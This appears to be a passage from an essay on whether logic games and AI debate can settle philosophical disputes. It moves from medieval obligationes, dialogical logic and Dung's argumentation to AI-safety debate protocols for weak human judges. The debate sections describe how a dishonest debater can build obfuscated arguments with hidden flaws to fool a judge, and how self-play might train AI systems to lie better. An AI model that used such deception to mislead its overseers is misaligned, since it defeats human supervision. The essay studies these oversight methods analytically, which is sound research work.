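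Medieval logicians did not agree on what it takes to stay consistent through an argument. The consistency of a set of statements was not a standard concept in early thirteenth-century logic, and the encyclopedia credits the obligationes with helping to develop it. Uckelman's *Obligationes as Formal Dialogue Systems* describes the goal of the game as establishing the consistency of a proposition. Historians still disagree about why people played it, partly because nothing seems to be in dispute, since neither player wants to learn about the subject of the statements, such as Atlanta.

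### Dialogical logic

Someone who referees an obligatio has to know already what follows from what. In 1958 the German philosopher and mathematician Paul Lorenzen proposed using a game to explain what it is for something to follow. He and Kuno Lorenz developed the idea into dialogical logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) presents in detail. The proponent states a thesis, and then the players take turns to attack each other's statements or defend their own. Each logical word has its own form of attack and defence, the same for both players:

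| Statement | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The attacker chooses A or B and requests it | The defender states the one requested |
| A or B | The attacker requests one of the two | The defender chooses which to state |
| If A, then B | The attacker states A | The defender states B |
| Not A | The attacker states A | None |
| Everything is F | The attacker names an object | The defender states that this object is F |
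| Something is F | The attacker requests an example | The defender names an object and states that it is F |

"And" differs from "or" only in who chooses which half gets defended. Someone who claims that both halves hold must be ready to defend either, so the attacker chooses, while someone who claims that at least one holds may pick the easier half.

Attacks and defences break statements down until only atomic claims remain, which contain no logical words (for example, "it is raining") and cannot be attacked. The proponent may state an atomic claim only if the opponent has already stated it, which stops him from winning by asserting whatever he needs. The opponent has no such restriction. The proponent can therefore rely only on factual claims that his opponent has granted. The encyclopedia traces this idea to Plato's *Gorgias*, where the best support for a claim is that the other person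 has conceded it. A player who has no legal move on his turn loses, and limits on repeating moves make every game finite.

In a game over the thesis "if p and q, then p", where p and q are atomic, the opponent attacks by stating "p and q". The proponent cannot answer with p until the opponent has stated p on its own, so he attacks her statement by requesting its left half. She has to state p. He then states p himself, which answers her original attack and leaves her with no move, so he wins. Neither player needed to know whether p was true.

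The proponent can win a game even if his thesis is not valid, meaning that its logical form alone does not guarantee it. For example, he can win with "p and (if p, then p)" if the opponent carelessly requests the right half, because she then attacks it by stating p, which he can repeat. If she requests the left half instead, he loses because he would have to state p before she had. Lorenzen and Lorenz therefore counted a formula as valid when the proponent has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the other player does. The logician Walter Felscher proved in 1985 that, under one set of rules, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is provable in intuitionistic logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* explains that changing two of the rules gives the same result for classical logic.

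This game has the features of Go that AlphaZero relied on. Every game ends, a computer can score it, and skill at arguing cannot change the score. A program that trained on it by self-play would be learning to find proofs. It would not become infallible, since no algorithm can decide for every formula of first-order logic (the logic of the six forms in the table) whether the proponent has a winning strategy. But the program could train without such an algorithm, because the outcome of each finished game would still be correct.

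### "p or not p"

The thesis "p or not p", known as the law of excluded middle, shows how much the result depends on the rules. The game begins in the same way under both sets:

1. The proponent states "p or not p".
2. The opponent attacks by requesting one of the two halves.
3. The proponent cannot state p, because it is atomic and the opponent has not stated it. He states "not p".
4. The opponent attacks "not p" by stating p.

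There is no defence against an attack on a "not", and the proponent cannot attack p because it is atomic. His only hope is to go back to the request in move 2 and answer it differently, since the opponent has now stated p. If the rules allow him to answer only the latest unanswered attack, which is move 4, he cannot go back, and he loses. If he may answer an old attack again, he makes a fifth move:

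5. The proponent states p, as a second answer to move 2.

The opponent has no move left, and the proponent wins.

The stricter rules give intuitionistic logic and the looser ones give classical logic. Classical logicians usually hold that every statement is either true or false, so "p or not p" holds even if nobody will ever find out which half is true. Intuitionists, whose best-known early advocate was the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, explain logical words in terms of proofs. They require a proof of one half of an "or" statement to prove the whole, and for an open problem in mathematics nobody has a proof of either half.

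One can argue for each set of rules in terms of the game. The proponent appears to be cheating when he says "not p" and then switches to p once the opponent has committed herself to p. On the other hand, he never claimed to know which half was true, and she has just admitted one of them. These arguments restate the two sides of the original dispute. The philosophical question is now which rules to use, and playing more games cannot settle it, because every result already assumes one set of rules.

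The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point against anyone who hoped that dialogues would provide a foundation for intuitionistic logic. If a small change to the rules produces classical logic instead, intuitionists need a separate reason for preferring their version. Felscher proposed one based on contention, hypothesis and relevance. Defenders of dialogical logic stress that the forms of attack and defence are identical in the two games, so "or" and "not" keep their meanings and only the procedure changes. This shows more exactly that the disagreement is about procedure, but someone still has to choose which procedure to use.

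The same thing happens with logics of necessity. Their games have several "contexts", which correspond roughly to possible situations, and the rules determine which of them the proponent may bring into play. Suppose the proponent defends "if it is necessary that p, then p". Under permissive rules, he can demand that the opponent apply her claim of necessity to the present context, and he wins. Under more restrictive rules, he can only use contexts that she has already introduced, and he loses because she has introduced none. The permissive rules seem right for necessity. But if we read the first half as "it ought to be that p", the restrictive rules look better, because people often fail to do what they ought to do. So we choose the rules based on what we already believe about necessity and obligation.

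### Hintikka's games

*Dialogue semantics versus game theoretical semantics* (1978) agrees with the criticism that Lorenzen's and Lorenz's dialogues are "parlour games", because the players never interact with anything outside language. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had designed games in which they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes these as contests between two players, Abelard and Eloise, over a sentence and a structure, which is a collection of objects together with the basic facts about them.

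In a game for the sentence "every student has read some book on the list", the structure is a class of students and a record of what each has read. Abelard picks a student, trying to make the sentence fail. Eloise then picks a book from the list and wins if the record shows that the student has read it. She has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true of the class, according to the definition of truth that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed in the 1930s. The same equivalence holds for every sentence of first-order logic.

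In Hintikka's game, a winning strategy tracks truth and not just validity, because the record already contains the answer to every atomic question and the players only combine these answers. Before anyone could play the game over "it is rational to take both boxes", someone would have to write down the facts about rationality, which is the same job a judge would do.

Some of Lorenzen's successors have also tried to add content to his games. In a framework called Immanent Reasoning, players can demand a reason even for an atomic claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim is that Bachir Diagne is from Senegal, and the reason might be a passport. This works well when both players accept a passport as a reason. But philosophers often have only an intuition to offer at that point, and they disagree about when an intuition is a good reason.

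In a joint paper with Krabbe on dialogues as a foundation for logic, Hodges doubts that games explain logical notions. He thinks they provide helpful metaphors and representations but no conceptual analysis, and that some of the standard explanations don't work. Krabbe's half of the paper tries to rescue Lorenzen's dialogues. A related worry is what a player achieves by winning, which *Logic and Games* calls the Dawkins question, after a similar question Richard Dawkins raised about games in evolutionary biology. For self-play, a modest answer is that a proponent with a winning strategy has shown that nobody can accept the opponent's concessions and consistently reject the proponent's thesis, though not that anyone should make those concessions.

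### Dung's abstract argumentation

Philosophers usually argue by giving reasons that other reasons can defeat, rather than strict proofs. A defeated argument may recover if the argument that defeated it is itself defeated. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory of this kind of conflict, starting from the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Given a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others, the theory determines which arguments can be accepted, regardless of their content.

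A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. The set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible, so someone who held exactly those arguments could answer every objection on the list. Dung then defines two ways of choosing what to accept, among others:

- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot take in any more arguments and remain admissible. There may be several.
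- The grounded extension is unique and more cautious. For a finite list, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument that these defend, and repeats the step until it adds nothing new.

Suppose argument A is that a defendant was at the scene because a witness saw him. Argument B, that the witness was not wearing her glasses, attacks A. Argument C, that she was wearing contact lenses, attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C enters the grounded extension first. C defends A by attacking B, so A enters next, and the grounded extension is {C, A}. This is also the only preferred extension. A has won, and anyone with the list of attacks can verify it.

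Now suppose there are just two arguments, and each attacks the other. Let E be the one-boxer's argument in Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers end up richer, and D the two-boxer's, that the being has already made its prediction. Both arguments have an attacker, so the grounded extension has nothing to start from and is empty. The set {E} is conflict-free and defends its member, since E attacks D, and the same holds for {D}. The two sets can't be combined without conflict, so each is a separate preferred extension and neither side has won.

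Logicians have also turned Dung's definitions into dialogue games. In one, the proponent may not repeat an argument, and he has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when it belongs to the grounded extension. If he puts forward E, the opponent answers with D, and the proponent loses because his only reply would be E again. In another, the proponent may repeat himself but the opponent may not, and he has a winning strategy for every argument that belongs to at least one preferred extension. He puts forward E, she answers with D, he repeats E, and she loses because she cannot repeat D. He would win the same way if he began with D. Self-play under the first rules would teach a program that both theories lose, and under the second that both win, so neither game would favour one theory over the other.

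More arguments can break the tie. If someone finds an argument F that attacks D, and nothing attacks F, the grounded extension becomes {F, E}. Philosophers seldom run out of objections, though, and a single counterattack from D on F would leave the grounded extension empty again. The method could settle more in a field where objections do run out. Another solution, which Trevor Bench-Capon proposed in 2003, is to rank the values that arguments appeal to, so that an attack fails if its target rests on a more important value. This yields a winner only for people who accept the ranking, and the dispute is often about how to rank those values.

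Dung's definitions also take the list of attacks as given, but whether one argument really undermines another is often the hard part of a philosophical dispute. A two-boxer may say that E doesn't attack D, because E shows only which people the being rewards. If that is right, removing E's attack from the list leaves only D's attack on E, so the grounded extension is {D} and the two-boxer wins.

### Consistency as a win condition

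These games can settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether claims contradict one another, and what players' concessions commit them to. They can't settle which premises to accept. A defender might reply that this matters less than it seems, because much philosophical progress consists of finding unnoticed contradictions.

History supports the reply well. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege, a German logician who had spent years trying to derive arithmetic from logic, and pointed out a contradiction in Frege's system. The system allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and that set is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. Frege had every reason to resist, but he conceded straight away. Gettier's cases raised a similar problem for the old definition of knowledge, which counted the people in his stories as knowing things that most readers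 were sure they did not know. Neither episode needed an impartial judge, because a contradiction, like a lost game of chess, is hard to argue away.

The contradiction did not show what should replace Frege's system, though. Russell limited which sets could be members of which, Ernst Zermelo limited which sets exist, and some later logicians have kept the troublesome sets and weakened the rules of inference. People chose among these options by asking which was simpler, more natural or more useful for mathematics. Similarly, a defender of the old definition of knowledge can avoid Gettier's conclusion by insisting that the people in his stories do know. Most philosophers find it easier to believe that the definition fails, but that is a judgement about plausibility, and logic permits either choice.

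A single contradiction can exclude very few positions. Suppose five claims cannot all be true but have no other logical connections. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to accept or reject each claim, and the contradiction rules out only the one that accepts all five, leaving 31. A program that found thousands of contradictions might narrow the possibilities considerably, but it would not rule out any consistent position.

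Newcomb's problem, still unresolved after decades of argument, is a harder test than a system that contains a contradiction. In an obligatio under Burley's rules, the positum could be "It is rational to take both boxes". The opponent proposes that people who take both boxes usually leave with less money. That is true in the story, so the respondent concedes it. The opponent then proposes that the rational choice is always the one whose takers usually leave with more. The negation of this follows from what the respondent has already accepted, so the rules require him to deny it.

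Another respondent can defend the positum "It is rational to take only the closed box" just as well. He concedes that taking both brings $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, but denies that it is always irrational to turn down a guaranteed extra $1,000. Both respondents avoid contradiction, each by rejecting the principle that matters most to the other side. The games make clear what each side must give up. This is useful, and philosophers spend much of their time working it out, but deciding which principle is worse to give up takes judgement.

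A respondent can also stay consistent by saying very little. If training only rewarded avoiding contradictions, a program could learn to doubt everything that did not follow from its thesis. Burley's third rule prevents this by making the respondent concede whatever he knows to be true. A referee can enforce the rule for a claim about where Atlanta is by checking a map. But if the opponent proposes that pleasure is the only good, the referee cannot penalise a wrong answer without knowing whether the claim is true and whether the respondent knows it.

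Surviving the questions doesn't prove that a position is consistent, either. A computer can check the derivation of a contradiction, but no program can confirm the consistency of every consistent theory. A respondent who has lasted a hundred rounds may lose the next, like the machine in Wei Dai's comparison that prints "no" and may later have to change it. The verdict can change only once, because no later argument can make claims consistent after someone has shown that they are contradictory.

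Finally, rules about contradiction apply to sentences with fixed meanings, and philosophers often dispute the meanings. In William of Ockham's account, a respondent could grant, deny or doubt what the opponent had said, or "distinguish" two senses of it. Suppose that a two-boxer grants that it is better to be the kind of person who takes only the closed box. The opponent claims a contradiction, and the two-boxer answers that "better" means one thing when we assess a person's character and another when we assess a single choice. He is consistent if the distinction is sound and has lost if it is an evasion, so someone has to judge the distinction before anyone can score the game.

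## What the theory of judged debate proves and assumes

Someone has to assess a distinction like the two-boxer's, and in judged debate that person is part of the game. In OpenAI's 2018 proposal, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei argue that the judge can be far weaker than the debaters and still pick the right winner, as long as the debaters play well. They and others have proved theorems to this effect, all of which assume that the judge can correctly settle the small question on which the debate ends.

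### The 2018 proposal

The game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, for instance whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries only to win.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and a debater who abandons that line, as Alice would by proposing Hawaii, loses. Refuting a single point is enough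 to win, unlike in competitive debate, where debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered.

The debaters learn by self-play, and the judge's verdict provides the result z that philosophy lacked. Because human time is expensive, a second model learns to predict the judge's verdicts and supplies most of the rewards. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer, because training rewarded opening answers that survived attack.

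All this depends on a claim in "AI Safety via Debate": "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical claim whose truth may vary by setting. If it holds, the three researchers hope that neither player can do better than to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. If it fails, self-play makes the players better at lying.

### Why two debaters can help a weak judge

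The theorem behind the proposal comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows as the question gets longer. A computer solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and here it represents a judge working alone. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, finding a way to seat 500 wedding guests so that no enemies share a table may take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a finished plan. NP represents a judge who hears one unopposed argument.

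PSPACE, which is thought to be a larger class, contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in any game with a polynomial limit on its length is in PSPACE, because a computer can try every continuation in turn and reuse the same memory each time.

A small formula shows how debate extends what a judge can decide from NP to PSPACE. Alice claims that for every x there is a y that differs from x, where x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Bob says this is false, and the judge can only compare two numbers. Bob picks 417 as x, trying to find a number that no y differs from. Alice answers with 418, and the judge sees that the numbers differ, so Alice wins. She could have won whichever number Bob picked.

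If the order is reversed to "there is a y that differs from every x", Alice must choose first. She picks 418, Bob picks the same number, and he wins. The judge made one comparison in each game and got both answers right, although there are a million pairs of numbers. The player who denies the formula chooses for each "for every", and the player who affirms it chooses for each "there is", as Abelard and Eloise do in Hintikka's games. Alice therefore has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

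Anyone can see the answers to these two formulas without a debate. But a formula with 20 alternating choices among ten options allows 10²⁰ games, and the judge sees only 20 choices and makes one check. Every problem in PSPACE can be reduced to evaluating formulas of this alternating kind, so for any such problem, some polynomial-time judge will get the right answer from a polynomial-length debate between perfect players.

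Irving and his co-authors illustrate the theorem with counting primes. There are 78,498 primes up to 1,000,000, but suppose Alice claims 78,499. Bob asks how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so Alice must give a false count for at least one half if her figures are to add up. Bob points to that half, and she has to split it again. After about 20 rounds, Alice is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

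The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge's final check is correct by definition. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the second assumption explicit. Its model starts from a function f that encodes people's true preferences and is hard for them to compute but easy for an AI. The debater who proposes an answer to a question x can win exactly when the answer equals f(x). Such a function plainly exists for questions about primes, but whether one exists for Newcomb's problem is part of the dispute. The 2018 proposal itself describes the complexity results only as analogies.

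### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the primes debate, Bob always knew which half contained the false count. Real debaters have limited time and computing power, and they may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates between people, many about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

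A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick calculation that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false. But if she could always tell which, she could factor the number by repeating the process with different values of X, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. She can say only that one of the two claims is wrong, and her opponent can likewise say that some step in her proof is wrong without identifying it.

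Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a careful judge, who might learn that factoring is much harder than checking a primality proof. They worried more about their physics debates, because they found no feature that reliably marked the dishonest arguments. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if her answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. If her answer is wrong, an average of five in every ten such subclaims are false, and she can use all ten as premises. She doesn't know which ones are false, so studying her behaviour would not help her opponent.

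Honest arguments were fragile as well. In two of Barnes and Christiano's partial examples, the largest gap between the debaters at any leaf was about 100 per cent versus 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

They concluded that the hopes based on PSPACE had been too optimistic. If the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, the conclusions worth trusting are roughly those that one debater could have proved in full to a checker. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step, because their confidence rests on concepts and experience the layperson lacks. Philosophers are in this position when they sense that an argument is bad before they can say which premise is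 at fault.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gets around obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each debater can also question separate copies of the other that have not seen the rest of the exchange, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

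The theorem covers any computation of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgement. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, slightly faster than the computation itself. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however large T is. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. If an AI drafted a long legal contract, for example, a human rater would see a few sentences instead of the whole document.

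The guarantee requires an argument short enough to write out in steps that people can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument written out this way can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to leave parts unwritten and explore only some of them, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

A second version of the theorem allows human judgements to be random. For example, Alice might be reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and reject one because it has a clear flaw. She must estimate the chance that a person would agree, say 3/4. If Bob challenges her, raters look at the study, and she wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. This version requires that small changes in people's opinions have limited effects on the conclusion. If the chance of each human answer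 changes by at most δ, the chance of the final answer must change by less than K × δ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is small compared with √T.

In this protocol, the debater who best predicts the raters' judgements wins. That seems right for flaws in a caffeine study, since competent readers can usually spot them. But if the step were "it is wrong to create a person whose life will be short but happy", Alice would win by predicting the raters' opinions, whether or not those opinions were correct. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list as an open problem whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some of the questions.

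### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let Alice leave most of her argument unwritten but change Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. If she has the direction right, she earns points in proportion to Bob's error. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

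Suppose Alice's argument has 100 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither player can tell which. Under the older rules Bob had to guess which one was false, and he would almost certainly guess wrong. Now he can say that one of the 100 is false, which makes the main claim false, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any of these estimates, because the subclaim she picks is very probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point.

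Bob could abuse this rule by lowering every probability a little until a good argument collapses. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. An argument that needs all of its five premises has ρ = 5, since a 2 per cent doubt about each can reduce confidence in the conclusion by at most 10 per cent. In the researchers' example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4.

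The theorem has two halves. In both, d is the number of levels in the argument.

- If Alice can answer every subquestion correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever Alice does, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computing power can hold her average payoff to about p/ρᵈ⁺¹, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly.

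Alice can therefore get the honest player's payoff only by answering nearly every question correctly. If her argument is unstable, Bob can win even when her conclusion is true, because the protocol cannot distinguish unstable arguments from obfuscated ones. The advantage from honesty can also be small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guaranteed payoff is 1/256, while the payoff in the last round can be as high as 1.

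Three of the researchers (Chen, Li and Xun) found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and fixed it with a new definition of stability in the July 2026 revision. The theorem is still restricted to sufficiently stable arguments, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also notes.

### The mere-addition argument as a debate

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It provides a good test of these results because one of its most famous arguments is short and has clearly separate premises. Derek Parfit published the argument in the 1980s, and this version puts numbers on people's welfare, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it:

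| Outcome | Who exists | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people | 100 each |
| A+ | The same people, plus 1 million others living far away | 100 each for the first group, 40 each for the others |
| B | The same 2 million people as in A+ | 80 each |

The argument is that A+ is at least as good as A and B is better than A+, so B is better than A. Each repetition of this step doubles the population and reduces welfare by a fifth. After 20 steps, more than a trillion people have a welfare of about 1.2 each, and the argument implies that this is better than a million people at 100. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

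Suppose the question is whether B is better than A, and Alice says yes. Her tree of premises looks like this:

- B is better than A.
  - 1: A+ is at least as good as A.
    - 1a: A+ only adds people whose lives are worth living, and it harms nobody.
    - 1b: An outcome that adds such people and harms nobody is at least as good.
  - 2: B is better than A+.
    - 2a: B has more total welfare, a higher average and more equality.
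    - 2b: When the same people exist, an outcome with more of all three is better.
  - 3: If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.

Bob says no and has to choose a premise to attack. Attacking 2a would lose, because the judge can work out that B contains 160 million units of welfare and A+ only 140 million. Premise 1a is true by description. So Bob attacks 1b. Alice replies that the first million people have everything they had before and the others are glad to be alive, so nobody in A+ has a complaint. Bob says that A+ contains a million people who have much less than others through no fault of their own, whereas A contains no such people and nobody there misses out. Alice asks whether it would really be better if a million happy people had never lived. Bob says that it would be no loss to them. They have reached a leaf, and the judge must say whether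 1b seems true.

One judge finds 1b, 2b and 3 all obvious. Bob loses whichever he attacks, so Alice has a winning strategy. Another judge accepts 2b and 3 but thinks 1b is false, so Bob has a winning strategy, which is to attack 1b. Neither debater made a mistake in either game. The 2018 theorem applies to both judges because it holds whatever answers a judge gives at the leaves. Perfect play shows what follows from those answers, but not which judge's answers are right.

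Going deeper would not necessarily help. Alice could support 1b with the principle that an outcome is at least as good as another if it is worse for nobody. But this principle implies 1b, so a consistent judge who still rejects 1b must reject the principle too. She must likewise reject at least one premise of any other valid argument for 1b. Alice can win only if the judge changes her mind, perhaps because she had not noticed the implication or had imagined that people at 40 were miserable. Debate could remove many disagreements that come from such mistakes.

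A third judge might accept all of Alice's premises and still be certain that a trillion barely good lives are not better than a million excellent ones. Alice wins if the debate stops at 1b, and Bob wins if he can make it stop at the trillion lives. The OpenAI proposal suggests selecting or training judges who show less belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. This helps with checking whether an argument is valid. But in philosophy, finding the conclusion incredible can be a respectable reason to reject a premise, and a judge trained never to reject one for that reason would favour Alice.

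Another suggested remedy is a majority vote among several judges. If 60 per cent of people accept 1b, and they all accept 2b and 3, a random panel of 101 judges will side with Alice about 98 times in 100. If only 40 per cent accept 1b, the panel will side with Bob as often. A larger panel reflects majority opinion more reliably, but that helps only if the majority is right.

Voting also creates a problem that Irving mentions in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). A group of rational people can vote yes on A, yes on B and no on C, even though A and B together imply C. Suppose one judge accepts everything in Alice's tree, one rejects only premise 1b, one rejects only premise 2b, and the last two also reject her conclusion. Each premise has a majority, but two of the three judges reject the conclusion, so Alice wins if the panel votes on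 premises and Bob wins if it votes on the conclusion. Irving suggested that a hybrid of voting on people's present judgements and voting after each person has reflected for a long time was probably necessary, but said he did not know what it would look like.

### Positions that rest on many weak considerations

The mere-addition argument fails if any of its premises is false. Many philosophical positions instead rest on a dozen or so considerations, none of them decisive. A game that a debater can win by refuting one point seems unfair to such positions.

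Suppose ten independent considerations each multiply the odds of a view over its rival by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the ten together give odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is 98 per cent confidence. If Bob completely refutes one of them, the odds are still about 38 to 1, or above 97 per cent confidence. A judge who applied the rule about single flaws would still name Bob the winner.

The 2018 proposal addresses this by letting the judge require the debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob may attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated her confidence in it. A commenter in an online discussion of the OpenAI proposal objected that this still leaves Alice at a disadvantage. Even an honest and well-calibrated debater will be somewhat overconfident on half of her points. Bob can ignore the rest, spend twice as long on each point he examines, and attack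 the one where she erred most. Alice could reply that she did as well as anyone could with her resources, but the judge would then need a theory of good reasoning with limited resources.

In the same discussion, Irving agreed with a related complaint, that short debates favour answers with short justifications, but said one could also call this a bias towards answers "that we can be confident of". He cared whether the bias produced misleading answers or merely less precise ones, including "I don't know". To aggregate evidence, the proposal suggests that one player summarise it and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations combine by simple addition, but the proposal leaves open whether it works in other cases.

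In a 2019 interview, Irving gave an example of how step-by-step debate can go wrong even with simple statistics. If Alice claims that the average person is 1.6 metres tall, the debate has to divide the world's population into halves, quarters and so on. A much shorter method is to pick one person at random and penalise Alice by the square of the difference between her claim and that person's height. Her best move is then to give the true average. Irving said that vaguer statistical intuition, such as a feeling that it will rain tomorrow based on years of watching the weather, was harder to fit into debate, and that the ideas for handling it were unresolved.

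The random check works because someone can measure a person's height. No similar measurement would show whether an intuition about, say, personal identity makes a theory 1.5 times as likely or only 1.2 times. With ten considerations, the first figure gives 98 per cent confidence and the second gives 86 per cent. Many intuitions may also have a common source, in which case the considerations are not independent and the odds cannot simply be multiplied.

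Prover-estimator debate handles some cases of this kind, since the majority of drug studies is itself a sum of weak evidence, but it needs a clear majority. If 51 of 101 equally weighty considerations favour a view, changing any one of the 51 reverses the result. If that one is picked at random, each has only a 1/51 probability of being changed, so ρ is 51 and the guaranteed payoff almost disappears. Positions that philosophers have disputed for decades are probably closer to this case than to a two-thirds majority.

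### Whether hard philosophy undermines debate

Irving co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper sets out how debate might contribute to an argument that an advanced AI system is safe. According to its online summary, the approach also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, evidence that training has explored enough strategies, and "good human input".

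In the comments, Wei Dai questioned the last of these. He thought that debates might push the human judges, or models imitating them, into situations unlike any they had experienced. People seem to deal with such situations by doing philosophy, which is slow. Irving broadly agreed with the concern. He planned to assume that people are right most of the time on ordinary questions, and to look for forms of debate that report uncertainty when a new kind of question is too far from those. He conceded that if too many important questions were unfamiliar, the method would not be competitive with less careful ones.

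Irving also suggested formalising part of a subject so that debates would rely less on people. Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that a formalisation is correct. He said that decision theory and Solomonoff induction had looked good at first, but further study had revealed flaws in both. Irving considered both successes in the way Newtonian physics is, wrong at the limits but useful over a wide range. Dai asked whether anyone would want a debate system whose judge answered every physics question with Newton's laws, especially if some of the participants were hostile.

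Irving replied that people can know the limits of a theory without knowing what should replace it. Physicists knew some of the limits of Newton's theory long before relativity. A debater could therefore win by showing that a question depends on using a theory outside the range in which people have tested it. The AI systems might know a better theory that people could not use, but people would at least avoid a wrong answer. He thought philosophy was in a similar state, with known cases where the older theories fail and several proposals to replace them but no clear winner. Dai thought decision theory was far more confusing than that.

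This reply fits the mere-addition debate fairly well. People formed their views about welfare mostly by comparing outcomes for the same people, and 1b is about adding new ones. Bob could argue that the judge's intuitions are unreliable there and that the right answer is "we don't know yet". If both judges accepted this, they would no longer pick different winners. But the first judge finds 1b obvious and may not accept that intuitions about it are unreliable. Measurements, such as those of Mercury's orbit, showed the limits of Newton's theory, but finding the limits of an intuition usually takes further judgement.

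The 2018 proposal already allowed a debater to win by admitting ignorance if she could justify it, but acknowledged that the right balance would be hard to find. If debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, everyone would notice that the debates were useless. But if they claimed to know an answer when they should have admitted ignorance, and no opponent exploited it, the mistake might go unnoticed.

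Another participant in the 2025 discussion distinguished two kinds of hard question. Some have a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find, and these are as much a problem for debate in technical subjects as in philosophy. Others, which the participant thought included questions in ethics and decision theory, have no true answer, and people have to deliberate about what they want. The participant therefore considered disputes of the second kind irrelevant to whether debate works as a technique. This is a fair defence of debate as a way of supervising AI systems, but it implies that debate through self-play would not settle those philosophical questions.

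Irving had been cautious about normative questions from the start. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that testing debate on them requires a source of truth, and he described two ways to get one. Researchers can use a case where they are confident about one aspect of the answer. For example, two résumés that differ only in whether the name sounds white or black should get the same verdict, whatever the right verdict is. Researchers can also take a question on which two experts agree and reward one of them for arguing the opposite. Both methods test debate on moral questions that are already at least partly settled.

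He thought that if debate worked for a broad range of tasks but not for deciding what humanity should do in the long run, people could set the remaining questions aside, get through the dangerous period of AI development and then take their time. He called it a strong assumption about the world that these questions can wait, because it fails if people have to choose at once, like a driver without brakes who must swerve left or right. Population ethics is hard to postpone, because how much a government should spend on preventing human extinction depends partly on whether adding future people makes the world better, and governments set their budgets every year.

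## What happens when people argue to win

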